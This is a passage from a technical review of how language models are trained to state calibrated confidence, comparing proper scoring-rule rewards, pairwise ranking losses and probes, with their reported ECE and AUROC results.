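ConfTuner has the lowest ECE on all three models, and Li and colleagues also report lower average ECE on four datasets outside the training data. But Qwen's confidence is still off by 42 points on the kind of question it trained on. The loss and its optimum are the same for every model, so Qwen's training must have stopped far from that optimum. Proving that a score is proper doesn't show how close a particular model will get to the optimum.

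### Rewarding Doubt: the log score as a reward

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning instead in *Rewarding Doubt*. The model states a confidence from 0 to 10, which they divide by ten to get *c*. The reward is ln *c* if the model's answer is right and ln(1 − *c*) if it is wrong. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the model more likely to state confidences that earn higher rewards.

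Because ln 0 is infinite, they clip *c* to lie between 0.001 and 0.999. A wrong answer with confidence 10 then scores −6.9, compared with −2.3 for confidence 9. Stating 10 therefore gives a higher expected score than stating 9 only if the answer has more than a 97.8% chance of being right. With the Brier score, that threshold would be 95%.

The model writes its answer first, and training treats that answer as fixed. The reward applies only to the confidence tokens, so unlike some other rewards, it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

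Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the TriviaQA question set for about seven days on one processor. One of their baselines measures agreement among ten sampled answers. Another is a probe, a small network that learns to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's activations.

| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
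| Agreement among ten answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or above, but afterwards it used much more of the scale. On QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers and the model rates its confidence in each answer it gives, separate training cut ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.695.

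The probe is the most informative comparison because it learns from the same kind of right-or-wrong marks without reinforcement learning. On TriviaQA, its ECE is indistinguishable from Rewarding Doubt's. On four further models, the probe had the lower ECE every time, with the widest gap on Qwen2.5-3B (0.019 against 0.148), while Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUROC on three of the four. The comparison is imperfect because the probe's prompt asked only for an answer and often produced less accurate answers. On Qwen2.5-3B, 25% of them were right, against 42% for Rewarding Doubt. Even so, the results give developers little reason to prefer the reward if they only want the right overall level of confidence. Its advantages are better ranking and a number that users can read in the answer.

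### RLCR: correctness and calibration in one reward

Rewarding Doubt does not train the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train the answer and the confidence together using RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyzes where it might be wrong, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is y − (c − y)², from the table at the start of this section, plus a reward for keeping to the format.

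Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. They also prove that, among answers with calibrated confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct, because that reward is p². The second result holds for any bounded proper scoring rule if correctness has enough weight. It fails for the logarithmic score, under which a model can earn a higher expected reward by deliberately answering wrongly.

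They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question (32 here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs, and they had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it, so that some questions would be hard or impossible to answer from the text.

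The main baseline trains a model with reinforcement learning on correctness and asks for its confidence afterwards. A stronger baseline adds a second 7B model, trained as a classifier to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
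| | Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| | Correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| | RLCR after a supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

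On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's ECE, Brier score and error rate are all 0.37, and its AUROC is 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence on every question would produce the same figures. RLCR removes nearly all of this miscalibration but lowers accuracy by 0.9 points.

In mathematics, RLCR matches the classifier on ECE but is much worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Damani and colleagues noticed that the model's analyses of its own uncertainty were generic and seldom referred to particular steps of a solution. So before RLCR training, they fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This warm-up raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, level with the classifier. RLCR also has the advantage of needing one model instead of two.

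Most of the gain on HotpotQA comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they asked the correctness-only model to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also report better calibration than the baselines on unfamiliar datasets, though the remaining error there is much larger.

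### From abstention thresholds to scoring rules

A seemingly different proposal is to reward a model for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a threshold *t* in the question: answer only if you are more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then has an expected payoff of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

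which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. With t = 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points, so answering pays only if the model is right more than three times in four.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B directly on this payoff, drawing a random threshold for each question and stating it in the prompt. This did not work, as the model's refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where mistakes carried no penalty.

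They then had the model always answer and state a confidence *c*. A rule outside the model shows the answer if *c* is at least the threshold *t* and abstains otherwise. Since *c* alone determines whether the answer is shown at any given threshold, the reward can be the average payoff over all thresholds.

To keep the payoffs bounded, Wu and colleagues rescale them to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. This leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. If all thresholds are equally likely, a right answer earns 1 for every threshold up to *c* and 2t − 1 for every threshold above it:

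∫₀ᶜ 1 dt + ∫_c¹ (2t − 1) dt = c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²

A wrong answer earns −c + (c − c²) = −c². Both cases fit the formula 2c × y − c², which is y − (c − y)² multiplied out. The average score in the threshold game is therefore the RLCR reward.

Averaging the original payoff without rescaling gives a different rule. Abstaining earns nothing, so only thresholds up to *c* count. A right answer earns *c*, and a wrong one earns

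−∫₀ᶜ t/(1 − t) dt = c + ln(1 − c)

The expected reward is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero at c = p, so this rule is proper too.

The scale of the payoff matters because it decides how much each threshold counts in the average. Rescaling multiplies the original payoff by 2(1 − t) and adds a term that does not depend on the model's answer, which makes high thresholds count for less. The logarithmic score comes from the same game with the most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Relative to the rescaled payoff, and leaving out constants, the weights and rewards are:

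| Weight on threshold *t* | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2c − c² | −c² |
| 1/(1 − t) | c | c + ln(1 − c) |
| 1/(t(1 − t)) | ln c | ln(1 − c) |

A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 scores −0.98 under the first rule, −3.6 under the second and −4.6 under the third. The second rule penalizes overconfidence heavily and underconfidence lightly, which a developer might want in a medical system where false assurance is the main danger. The choice of proper rule doesn't move the optimum, but it does affect which errors training corrects first and which ones remain if the model never reaches it.

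Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the first rule and with a clipped version of the third. They tested it on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. They measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE that does not use bins.

| Method | AIME 2024: smoothed ECE | AUROC | BeyondAIME: smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
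| Correctness only | 0.223 | 0.877 | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Brier form | 0.032 | 0.955 | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Logarithmic form | 0.075 | 0.894 | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| PPO's critic | 0.070 | 0.909 | 0.061 | 0.881 |

The Brier form ranks answers better than the logarithmic form on both sets. The scoring rule may not be the reason, because the researchers trained the Brier version with PPO and the logarithmic version with GRPO, which they found more stable for that reward.

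The result in the last row is a challenge to the whole approach. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn. When the reward is correctness, the critic learns to estimate the probability of being right by minimising squared error, which is the Brier score. On BeyondAIME, these estimates were better calibrated than either form of stated confidence, even though they are a by-product of ordinary training. However, using them requires keeping the critic and running it alongside the model, and they don't appear in the answer.

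The same reward can train confidence in each step of a solution, even though only the final answer is graded. Wu and colleagues had the model rate each step, combined the ratings into one number, and applied the reward to that number. Multiplying the ratings works poorly for single steps. Ten ratings of 80% multiply to 11%, which is a suitable confidence for a wrong solution even if every rating is too high. With the lowest rating instead, the model has to rate at least one step low to give a wrong solution low confidence. With GPT-5 judging the steps on BeyondAIME, AUROC for single steps was 0.617 before training, 0.741 after training with the product, and 0.788 after training with the minimum.

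### Confidence values the model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. If the model almost never states 30% confidence, training provides almost no evidence that stating 30% would have received a higher reward.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured how narrow the range of stated confidence is before training. Three open models, including Qwen3-8B, each answered a set of mathematics questions ten times. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence in wrong answers also clustered at a few high values.

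The paper proves that this slows learning. Treat each confidence value as an option with its own raw score, and let πᵢ be the probability that the model states value *i*. If uᵢ is the expected reward for that value and J the average over all values, the slope that training follows is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0.30 with probability 0.02. Under the Brier score, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the logit for 0.30 is about 0.008. If the model stated the two values equally often, the slope would be about 0.106, or about 13 times as steep. These slopes are averages, and training on actual samples is worse because about half of all groups of 32 samples would not include 0.30 at all.

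ConfTuner avoids the sampling problem because its loss covers every confidence token at once, but it still has the weak slope. Each term in the gradient of its loss has the same factor qᵢ, so a number the model rarely writes still gains probability slowly. This could be one reason the same loss worked much better on Llama than on Qwen, though nobody has tested it.

The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and its own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, correct responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the success rate, so the best single confidence for the question under a proper scoring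 rule is unchanged.

The model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. To balance them, CalibSFT draws equal numbers of responses for each target value. It trains the confidence tokens on all responses, but trains the reasoning and answer only on correct ones, so the model does not learn to imitate its own mistakes.

CalibSFT uses cross-entropy for this stage, which trains the model to reproduce the spread of the targets rather than their average. A model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would output 0.8 for some and 0.3 for others at random. Those confidences would be a poor final result, but they give the reinforcement learning stage a range of values to reinforce.

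The table shows averages over eight mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, with and without CalibSFT before the reinforcement learning. CoCA, DCPO and C3RL are other methods that train answers and confidence together.

| Method | ECE without | ECE with | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.811 | 0.870 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.807 | 0.856 |
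| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.782 | 0.851 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.684 | 0.797 |

Both measures improve for all five methods. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning reaches an ECE of 0.142, about the same as RLCR alone, but its AUROC is lower, at 0.799.

The results also suggest that the narrow starting point limits RLCR less than the theory implies. The paper reports that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, yet on the eight benchmarks RLCR alone has an AUROC of 0.824, against 0.719 for the original model, so it learned to rank answers better without CalibSFT. One likely reason is that the proof gives each confidence value an independent score, while in a real network the values share weights, so what the network learns about one value can carry over to others.

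### An anchor against extreme confidence

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) describe a different failure in *Just how sure are you?*. They trained models to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images and state their confidence, starting from ConfTuner's loss. In theory, a model that is right half the time should settle at a confidence of 0.5, but they report that training with the Brier loss pushed confidence to extreme values.

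Their loss has four parts:

L = λ × Brier + (1 − λ) × anchor + α × alignment + β × KL

The Brier term compares each confidence token with the share of ten sampled responses that were right, which is a less noisy target than the correctness of a single response. The anchor is the squared distance between the confidence and 0.5. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ) keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before training.

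The alignment term makes confidence depend on evidence. Each question appears in four versions, with the real image or a black one, and with the original answer options or altered ones. The term penalises the squared difference between the change in confidence and the change in accuracy across versions. If blacking out the image lowers accuracy from 80% to 30%, confidence should also fall by 50 percentage points.

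The anchor gives up the property that makes proper scoring rules attractive. Taken together, the Brier and anchor terms are smallest at

c = λp + (1 − λ)/2

With λ = 0.2, the value chosen for MedGemma-4B, an answer that is 90% likely to be right should get a confidence of 0.58, and one that is 10% likely to be right should get 0.42. The alignment term can restore differences in confidence between the four versions of a question, but it depends only on those differences, so the average confidence over the four is still pulled towards 0.5.

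The results on OmniMedVQA, the dataset that supplied the 4,000 training questions, fit this analysis:

| Model | Method | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Before training | 0.146 | 0.219 | 0.628 | 70.5% |
| | ConfTuner | 0.074 | 0.194 | 0.708 | 69.3% |
| | Four-part loss | 0.184 | 0.111 | 0.926 | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Before training | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.567 | 58.7% |
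| | ConfTuner | 0.068 | 0.148 | 0.860 | 67.4% |
| | Four-part loss | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.884 | 66.0% |

The four-part loss ranks answers best on both models, but its ECE is about twice ConfTuner's or more, and on MedGemma its ECE is higher than before training. MedGemma's mean confidence was 0.72 on right answers and 0.32 on wrong ones, or about 0.64 overall, while its accuracy was 0.81. The model has become underconfident, as one would expect from the anchor.

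Most of the improvement in ranking comes from the alignment term. Without it, MedGemma's AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.736. Senoglu and colleagues report no similar test of removing the anchor, so the evidence that it prevents a collapse is weak. Their ConfTuner run on MedGemma had no anchor and did not collapse either, with a mean confidence of 0.66 on right answers and 0.53 on wrong ones. That run used single right-or-wrong marks and only the original version of each question, so it doesn't rule out a collapse without the anchor under their own training set-up.

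They included λ = 1, which removes the anchor, in their search over settings and chose lower values. But they selected the setting with the highest AUROC, which cannot detect confidence squeezed towards 0.5 if the order stays the same. The chosen λ was 0.2 for MedGemma and 0.6 for Qwen2-VL on the same dataset, and 0.7 for MedGemma on another, so a developer who adds the anchor still has to tune a penalty for each model and dataset.

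## Contrasting correct answers with incorrect ones

Many users of confidence scores only need them to rank answers correctly. A hospital that can check 100 answers a day needs the 100 most likely to be wrong, and if the ranking is the same, it picks the same 100 whether their scores are around 0.3 or around 0.8. Developers can correct the overall level of the scores later, but that won't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original scores don't. This is the argument for training on pairs of right and wrong answers. AUROC, which measures ranking, is computed from such pairs, so a loss on them trains the ranking directly.

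Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, work on a problem where confidence scores only need to put cases in the right order. A language model judges which of two responses is better, and it should decide only the cases in which people would probably agree with it. The researchers use 500 human-labelled cases to find a confidence threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least 85% of the time. The scores don't have to be probabilities, because the labelled cases set the threshold. But agreement has to rise with confidence, or raising the threshold would not make the judge's decisions more reliable.

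### Margin and logistic pair losses

Let *s* be the score of an answer and *d* the score of a right answer minus the score of a wrong one. AUROC counts the pairs with *d* above zero, and a count moves in jumps, which gives training no slope to follow. Two smoother losses stand in for it:

margin loss = max(0, m − d)

logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−d))

The margin loss is zero once the right answer leads by *m*. With *m* = 1, the loss is 0.5 for a lead of 0.5 and zero for a lead of 3. The logistic loss for the same leads is 0.47 and 0.05, and it never reaches zero.

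Jin and colleagues combine the two by applying a steep logistic loss to d − m. Their estimator is a small network that reads the judge's probabilities under several sets of example annotations. It is trained on 5,000 pairs, each containing one case where the judge agreed with people and one where it did not. A wider margin is harder to satisfy on the training pairs but tightens their bound on ranking errors in new data, so they learn *m* during training. With Llama-3-70B as judge on the AlpacaEval dataset, AUROC was 0.599 for the judge's own probability, 0.673 for an estimator trained with an ordinary ranking loss, and 0.705 with the adaptive margin. They did not train the same estimator with cross-entropy, so the results show that training an estimator and adapting the margin help, but not whether using pairs does.

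Pairing correct answers with incorrect ones is difficult on training data, because an overfitted network gets almost all of it right. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced the correctness ranking loss, which avoids this problem by using how often the network has classified each image correctly so far in training. If the network got one image right in 90% of the passes and another in 60%, the loss is zero only when the network's confidence in the first is at least 0.3 higher. An image that the network learned late or kept forgetting therefore gets lower confidence, even if the network now classifies it correctly.

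The score in a pair loss can be a confidence or a similarity between internal representations, the vectors of activations that a network computes on the way to its answer. A term on confidence directly changes the number that users see, while a term on representations moves the vectors of right and wrong answers apart, which affects confidence only if the network computes it from those vectors.

### What pairs cannot set

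Add a constant *b* to every score. For any right answer *i* and wrong answer *j*,

(sᵢ + b) − (sⱼ + b) = sᵢ − sⱼ

Adding the same constant *b* to every score does not change AUROC or any loss that depends only on score differences. The slope of such a loss with respect to *b* is zero everywhere, so training on it gives no information about *b*.

Suppose the scores are log-odds, with 2 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which correspond to confidences of 88% and 50%. Subtracting 3 from both scores lowers the confidences to 27% and 5%, but the logistic loss on their difference is still 0.127. Shifting scores that are already probabilities also leaves the loss unchanged, as long as they stay between 0 and 1. The correctness ranking loss has the same limitation because it fixes only the differences in confidence.

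If both answers in every pair come from the same question, the constant can differ from question to question without changing the loss. Such pairs teach a model which of its answers to a question is better, but not which questions are hard. Users usually see one answer per question, so they rely on how confidence ranks answers to different questions. Pairs drawn from different questions train that ranking and leave only one constant undetermined for the whole set.

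For such pairs the logistic loss otherwise does well. Take two answers with true probabilities *p* and *q* of being right, and suppose exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the first is

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)) = σ(L(p) − L(q)), where L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logistic pair loss is the logarithmic score for predicting which answer is correct, so it is smallest when *d* equals L(p) − L(q) for every pair. The optimal scores are therefore the true log-odds plus one unknown constant. Temperature scaling cannot remove that constant because it only rescales the log-odds. Fitting an offset can remove it, as can adding a pointwise loss such as cross-entropy or the Brier score during training.

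A margin loss also distorts the differences in confidence. If two answers are correct with probabilities p = 0.70 and q = 0.65, only the first is right in 24.5% of cases and only the second in 19.5%. Because the first case is more common, the expected margin loss keeps falling until the gap in confidence reaches *m*, whatever the true gap. A margin of 0.2 therefore produces a gap four times too large, and a pointwise loss used alongside it has to narrow that gap.

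### LACIE: pairs from one question, judged by a listener

A reader can also infer confidence from a model's tone, so a model that never states a number may still mislead. In 2024, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, in *LACIE*, trained models on how their answers come across. Mistral-7B answered 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second copy of the model, acting as the listener, gave a probability of accepting each response, and the researchers blanked out the answer itself so that the listener had to judge by the wording. A response counted as accepted if that probability was above 0.66, the median. They then ranked the responses to each question:

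1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
2. right and rejected
3. wrong and accepted

DPO training used about 14,000 pairs from this ranking. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, but the acceptance threshold was the same for every question. This gives the wording a fixed reference point that a plain within-question ranking lacks. Oddly, the ranking places a hesitantly worded wrong answer above an equally hesitant right one.

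Five people then judged Mistral-7B's answers to 100 trivia questions, before and after this training, without counting the questions they could answer themselves.

| Answer and decision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones as before. This is rare evidence of a benefit to users rather than a better score on a metric, though it comes from fewer than 80 answers per model.

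Some of the benefit may come from the trained model answering fewer questions. On the automatic test's 1,000 questions, it gave no answer 25% of the time, up from 0.8%. If the share was similar in the human test, about 20 of the 78 items would have had no answer, which could account for most of the 24 rejections.

Training with the simulated listener improved the ranking of answers by confidence more than it improved calibration. Across three base models, AUROC rose by an average of 0.207, while ECE (with all bins weighted equally) fell by 0.078. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on preferences based only on correctness. This gave an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 with the listener, so pairing right and wrong answers helped little until the ranking also accounted for their wording.

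### CARE: thresholds from many questions

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, do compare answers across questions. Their method, CARE, pools 384 answers in mathematics training, 32 to each of 12 questions, and sorts them by stated confidence. For a permitted error rate such as 5%, it finds the threshold τ that accepts the most answers while keeping errors among them within 5%. An answer with confidence *c* then earns

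(c − τ)² if it is right and above τ, or wrong and below it

−(c − τ)² if it is on the other side

With τ = 0.5, a correct answer scores 0.04 at confidence 0.7 and −0.04 at 0.3. CARE repeats this calculation for seven permitted error rates from 0 to 25%. It compares each answer with a threshold that depends on the whole pool, so it is not strictly a pairwise loss.

The paper's main measure is coverage, the largest share of answers a user can accept without exceeding a permitted error rate. The table gives averages over three mathematics test sets for Qwen2.5-7B. RLCR, from the previous section, adds a Brier reward to the correctness reward. The separate classifier is the second model used as RLCR's baseline in that section.

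| Permitted errors | RLCR | Separate classifier | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 33.6% | 42.4% |
| 10% | 32.9% | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| 20% | 57.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| 30% | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.4% |

The jump from 0.8% to 42.4% is partly because RLCR's model mostly states confidences to one decimal place. A user has to accept or reject all answers with the same confidence together, so if the highest value the model uses is 0.9 and 7% of those answers are wrong, coverage at 5% error is zero. CARE therefore adds two rewards for varied confidences, one for spreading them over the scale and one for using values that few other answers in the pool have.

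In the ablation with the Brier reward and the two variety rewards but no thresholds, coverage at 5% was 16.3%. The average error rate over all levels of coverage was 19.3%, the same as RLCR's, so variety broke some of the ties without improving the order overall. Adding the threshold rewards lowered that average to 12.5%. Dropping the Brier reward from the full method made little difference to the order; the average was 12.1%.

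Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that rewards like RLCR's drive confidence to 0 and 1. This is true for a single answer but not on average, because the Brier score is proper. Their own threshold reward does favor extreme confidence on average. For a fixed τ and an answer with true probability *p* of being correct, its expected value is (2p − 1)(c − τ)² when the confidence *c* is above the threshold and −(2p − 1)(c − τ)² when it is below. This value rises with *c* if *p* is above 0.5 and falls if *p* is below 0.5, so the best confidence is 1 or 0 respectively, as with absolute error. The variety rewards counteract this by spreading the confidences out, which may be why coverage at 5% fell to 20.1% without the reward for spreading them over the scale.

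When the pool held only the 32 answers to one question, coverage at 5% was zero. The researchers attribute this to the pool's small size, but it could also be because answers to a single question cannot teach a model which questions are hard. The experiment changed the pool's size and the number of questions together, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Larger pools were not always better. A pool of 2,304 current answers gave 28.7% coverage, while pools that included answers from earlier stages of training gave zero.

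The gains also depend on the model and the task. For the smaller Gemma 4 E2B, coverage at 5% rose from zero to 58.2% on HotpotQA but only to 0.7% in mathematics.

CARE's confidences need not match probabilities, so Rodriguez and Rohrbach correct them afterwards by multiplying their log-odds by a positive number and adding a constant. Comparisons between answers do not determine this constant.

### BICR: the same question without its image

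A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image, for example by saying that a banana is yellow. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use pairs to lower confidence in such guesses. Their method, BICR (blind-image contrastive ranking), leaves the model frozen and trains a small probe on its activations just before it starts to answer. Each training question appears once with its image and once with a black rectangle. When the model's answer to the real image is right, the ranking term is

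max(0, γ − (c_real − c_black))

where γ, chosen separately for each training run, averaged between 0.09 and 0.17 for the models they describe. The probe needs the black image only in training.

Unlike the other pairs in this section, which contrast a right answer with a wrong one, these train the probe to base its confidence on activations that depend on the image. The hope is that those activations also indicate whether the answer is right. The table shows averages over five models, each with five training runs.

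| Probe's loss | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Brier and ranking | 0.071 | 0.184 | 0.786 |
| Without the ranking term | 0.081 | 0.196 | 0.753 |
| Without the Brier term | 0.085 | 0.190 | 0.780 |
| Cross-entropy only | 0.092 | 0.199 | 0.753 |

Removing the ranking term lowers AUROC the most, and removing the Brier term raises ECE the most. One reason the Brier term matters is that the cross-entropy term weights right answers by the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. If 70% of the training answers are right, the confidence that minimises this weighted loss for an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right is only 0.5, and the Brier term pulls that confidence back up.

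The ranking term also improves ECE, even though it cannot set the level of confidence by itself. Adding it reduced the share of answers that the probe gave a confidence above 0.5 from 66.8% to 60.1%. In the bins at 0.6 and above, it reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.7 to 5.2.

A probe with the same design and the same search over settings, but trained with cross-entropy alone, reached an AUROC of 0.766. The gain over that probe is 0.021, compared with 0.033 in the ablation.

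The choice of a black image needs more explanation than the paper gives. On Qwen3-VL-8B, AUROC was 0.801 with black images and 0.678 with white ones, although a white rectangle contains no more information than a black one. The rival probe, which used no substitute image, reached 0.772. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that black gives the clearest contrast, but the comparison may be faulty. They report an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.51 to 0.54 for the white, noisy, blurred and shuffled images. Guessing would score about 0.69, the share of answers the model gets right, and a probe with an AUROC near 0.7 should score higher than that. These runs may have used a different test set or counted wrong answers, rather than correct ones, as positives.

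### When pair losses do worse than cross-entropy

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, found that training with a loss built from AUROC often doesn't produce a higher AUROC than training with other losses. They trained classifiers to separate two classes of images or texts, such as contradictory sentence pairs from other sentence pairs. The task is not confidence estimation, but the pair losses are the same, with the two classes in place of right and wrong answers.

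The worst result came from the margin loss, also known as hinge loss. On one set of sentence pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUROC of 0.724 with cross-entropy and 0.520 with the margin loss, which is barely better than guessing. After a warm-up, a first stage of training with cross-entropy, the margin loss reached 0.704. Averaged over the eight text tasks for this model, the results were:

| Loss | AUROC, pairs from the start | AUROC, after a cross-entropy warm-up |
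|---|---|---|
| Margin (hinge) | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| Logistic | 0.804 | 0.845 |
| Squared margin | 0.866 | 0.867 |

Cross-entropy alone averaged 0.862. The warm-up improves the two weaker losses, but they still score below cross-entropy, and the best pair loss gains only half a point. On four image tasks with the DenseNet121 network, the squared margin after a warm-up gained 1.7 points on average, but on three of the four tasks the spread between runs was larger than the gain.

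Chen and colleagues explain the differences by how hard each loss pushes on a pair. This is the slope of the loss, shown here for a margin of 1:

| Lead of the right answer | Margin | Logistic | Squared margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (badly misordered) | 1 | 0.98 | 10 |
| 0 (tied) | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 (clearly in order) | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

The margin loss pushes equally hard on a pair of answers with tied confidence and on a pair where the incorrect answer has much higher confidence. If every pair in a batch violates the margin, the update depends only on the average confidence of the correct answers and that of the incorrect ones. The squared margin loss pushes hardest on the most badly misordered pairs and not at all on pairs that already satisfy the margin.

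The warm-up helps because a low cross-entropy limits how many pairs can be badly misordered. If a positive example scores at least *M* below a negative one, then either the positive scores at most −M/2 or the negative scores at least M/2, and that example has a cross-entropy of at least ln(1 + e^(M/2)). The share of pairs misordered by *M* or more is therefore at most the sum of the two classes' average cross-entropies, divided by ln(1 + e^(M/2)). If that sum is 0.2 and M = 4, at most 9% of pairs are misordered this badly when the pair loss takes over. A pretrained model may already have few such pairs, which would explain why the warm-up adds so little to the squared margin on Qwen.

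BICR's ranking term is a margin loss, but BICR always combines it with cross-entropy. This pointwise loss sets the level of confidence, and it may also keep the ranking term from failing.

### HonestVQA: a weighted loss with a contrastive term

HonestVQA, the method in *The Confidence Paradox*, applies a contrastive term to internal representations. It is for models that answer questions about documents such as receipts and forms. The full loss is

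λ₁ × [α × c × (1 if wrong, 0 if right) + β × cross-entropy] + λ₂ × max(0, m − sim(h, h₊) + sim(h, h₋))

The part in square brackets is the confidence penalty from the section on weighted losses, whose optimum lies below the true probability. In the contrastive part, *h* is the vector for a question and answer, and "sim" is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for vectors with the same direction. h₊ comes from an answer that agrees with the correct one and is worded similarly, while h₋ comes from a wrong answer with confidence above 0.8 and little probability spread over other answers. If *h* has a similarity of 0.6 to h₊ and 0.5 to h₋, and *m* is 0.3, the term is 0.2, and training moves *h* towards h₊ and away from h₋.

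The document model's encoder stays frozen, and training adjusts a projection head, a small network that maps the encoder's output to the vectors being compared. The paper reports that accuracy rose by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points in all nine combinations of three document models and three datasets. It also introduces two measures, the Honesty Score and the Ethical Confidence Index, and reports that both improved in every combination. The table gives the ablation on SpDocVQA, a set of scanned documents. The starting point is the document model LayoutLMv3, whose results match the full version.

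| Version | Accuracy | Honesty Score as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.3% | 0.185 |
| Both terms | 75.9% | 0.113 |
| Without the weighted term | 72.1% | 0.172 |
| Without the contrastive term | 73.0% | 0.160 |

The two terms appear to work far better together than either does alone, but the contribution of the confidence penalty is unknown because no version has cross-entropy without it. The weighted term includes both, so removing that term also removes the only direct training on the correct answer.

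It is also unclear how the answers could improve. A projection head that only produces vectors for comparison cannot change the document model's answers or its confidence in them. If training changed only this head, the weighted term would have no effect, because it depends only on the answer probabilities. Training must also have changed some other part of the model, which the paper does not identify.

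A bigger problem is that the results tables mark lower scores as better for both measures, although higher is better by the paper's own definitions. The Honesty Score is defined as 1 minus the average absolute error, and the Ethical Confidence Index is the same as AUROC. The reported scores also fall. Taken literally, AUROC for LayoutLMv3 on SpDocVQA dropped from 0.210, already far worse than guessing, to 0.132. The tables most likely show 1 minus each score, in which case AUROC rose from 0.790 to 0.868.

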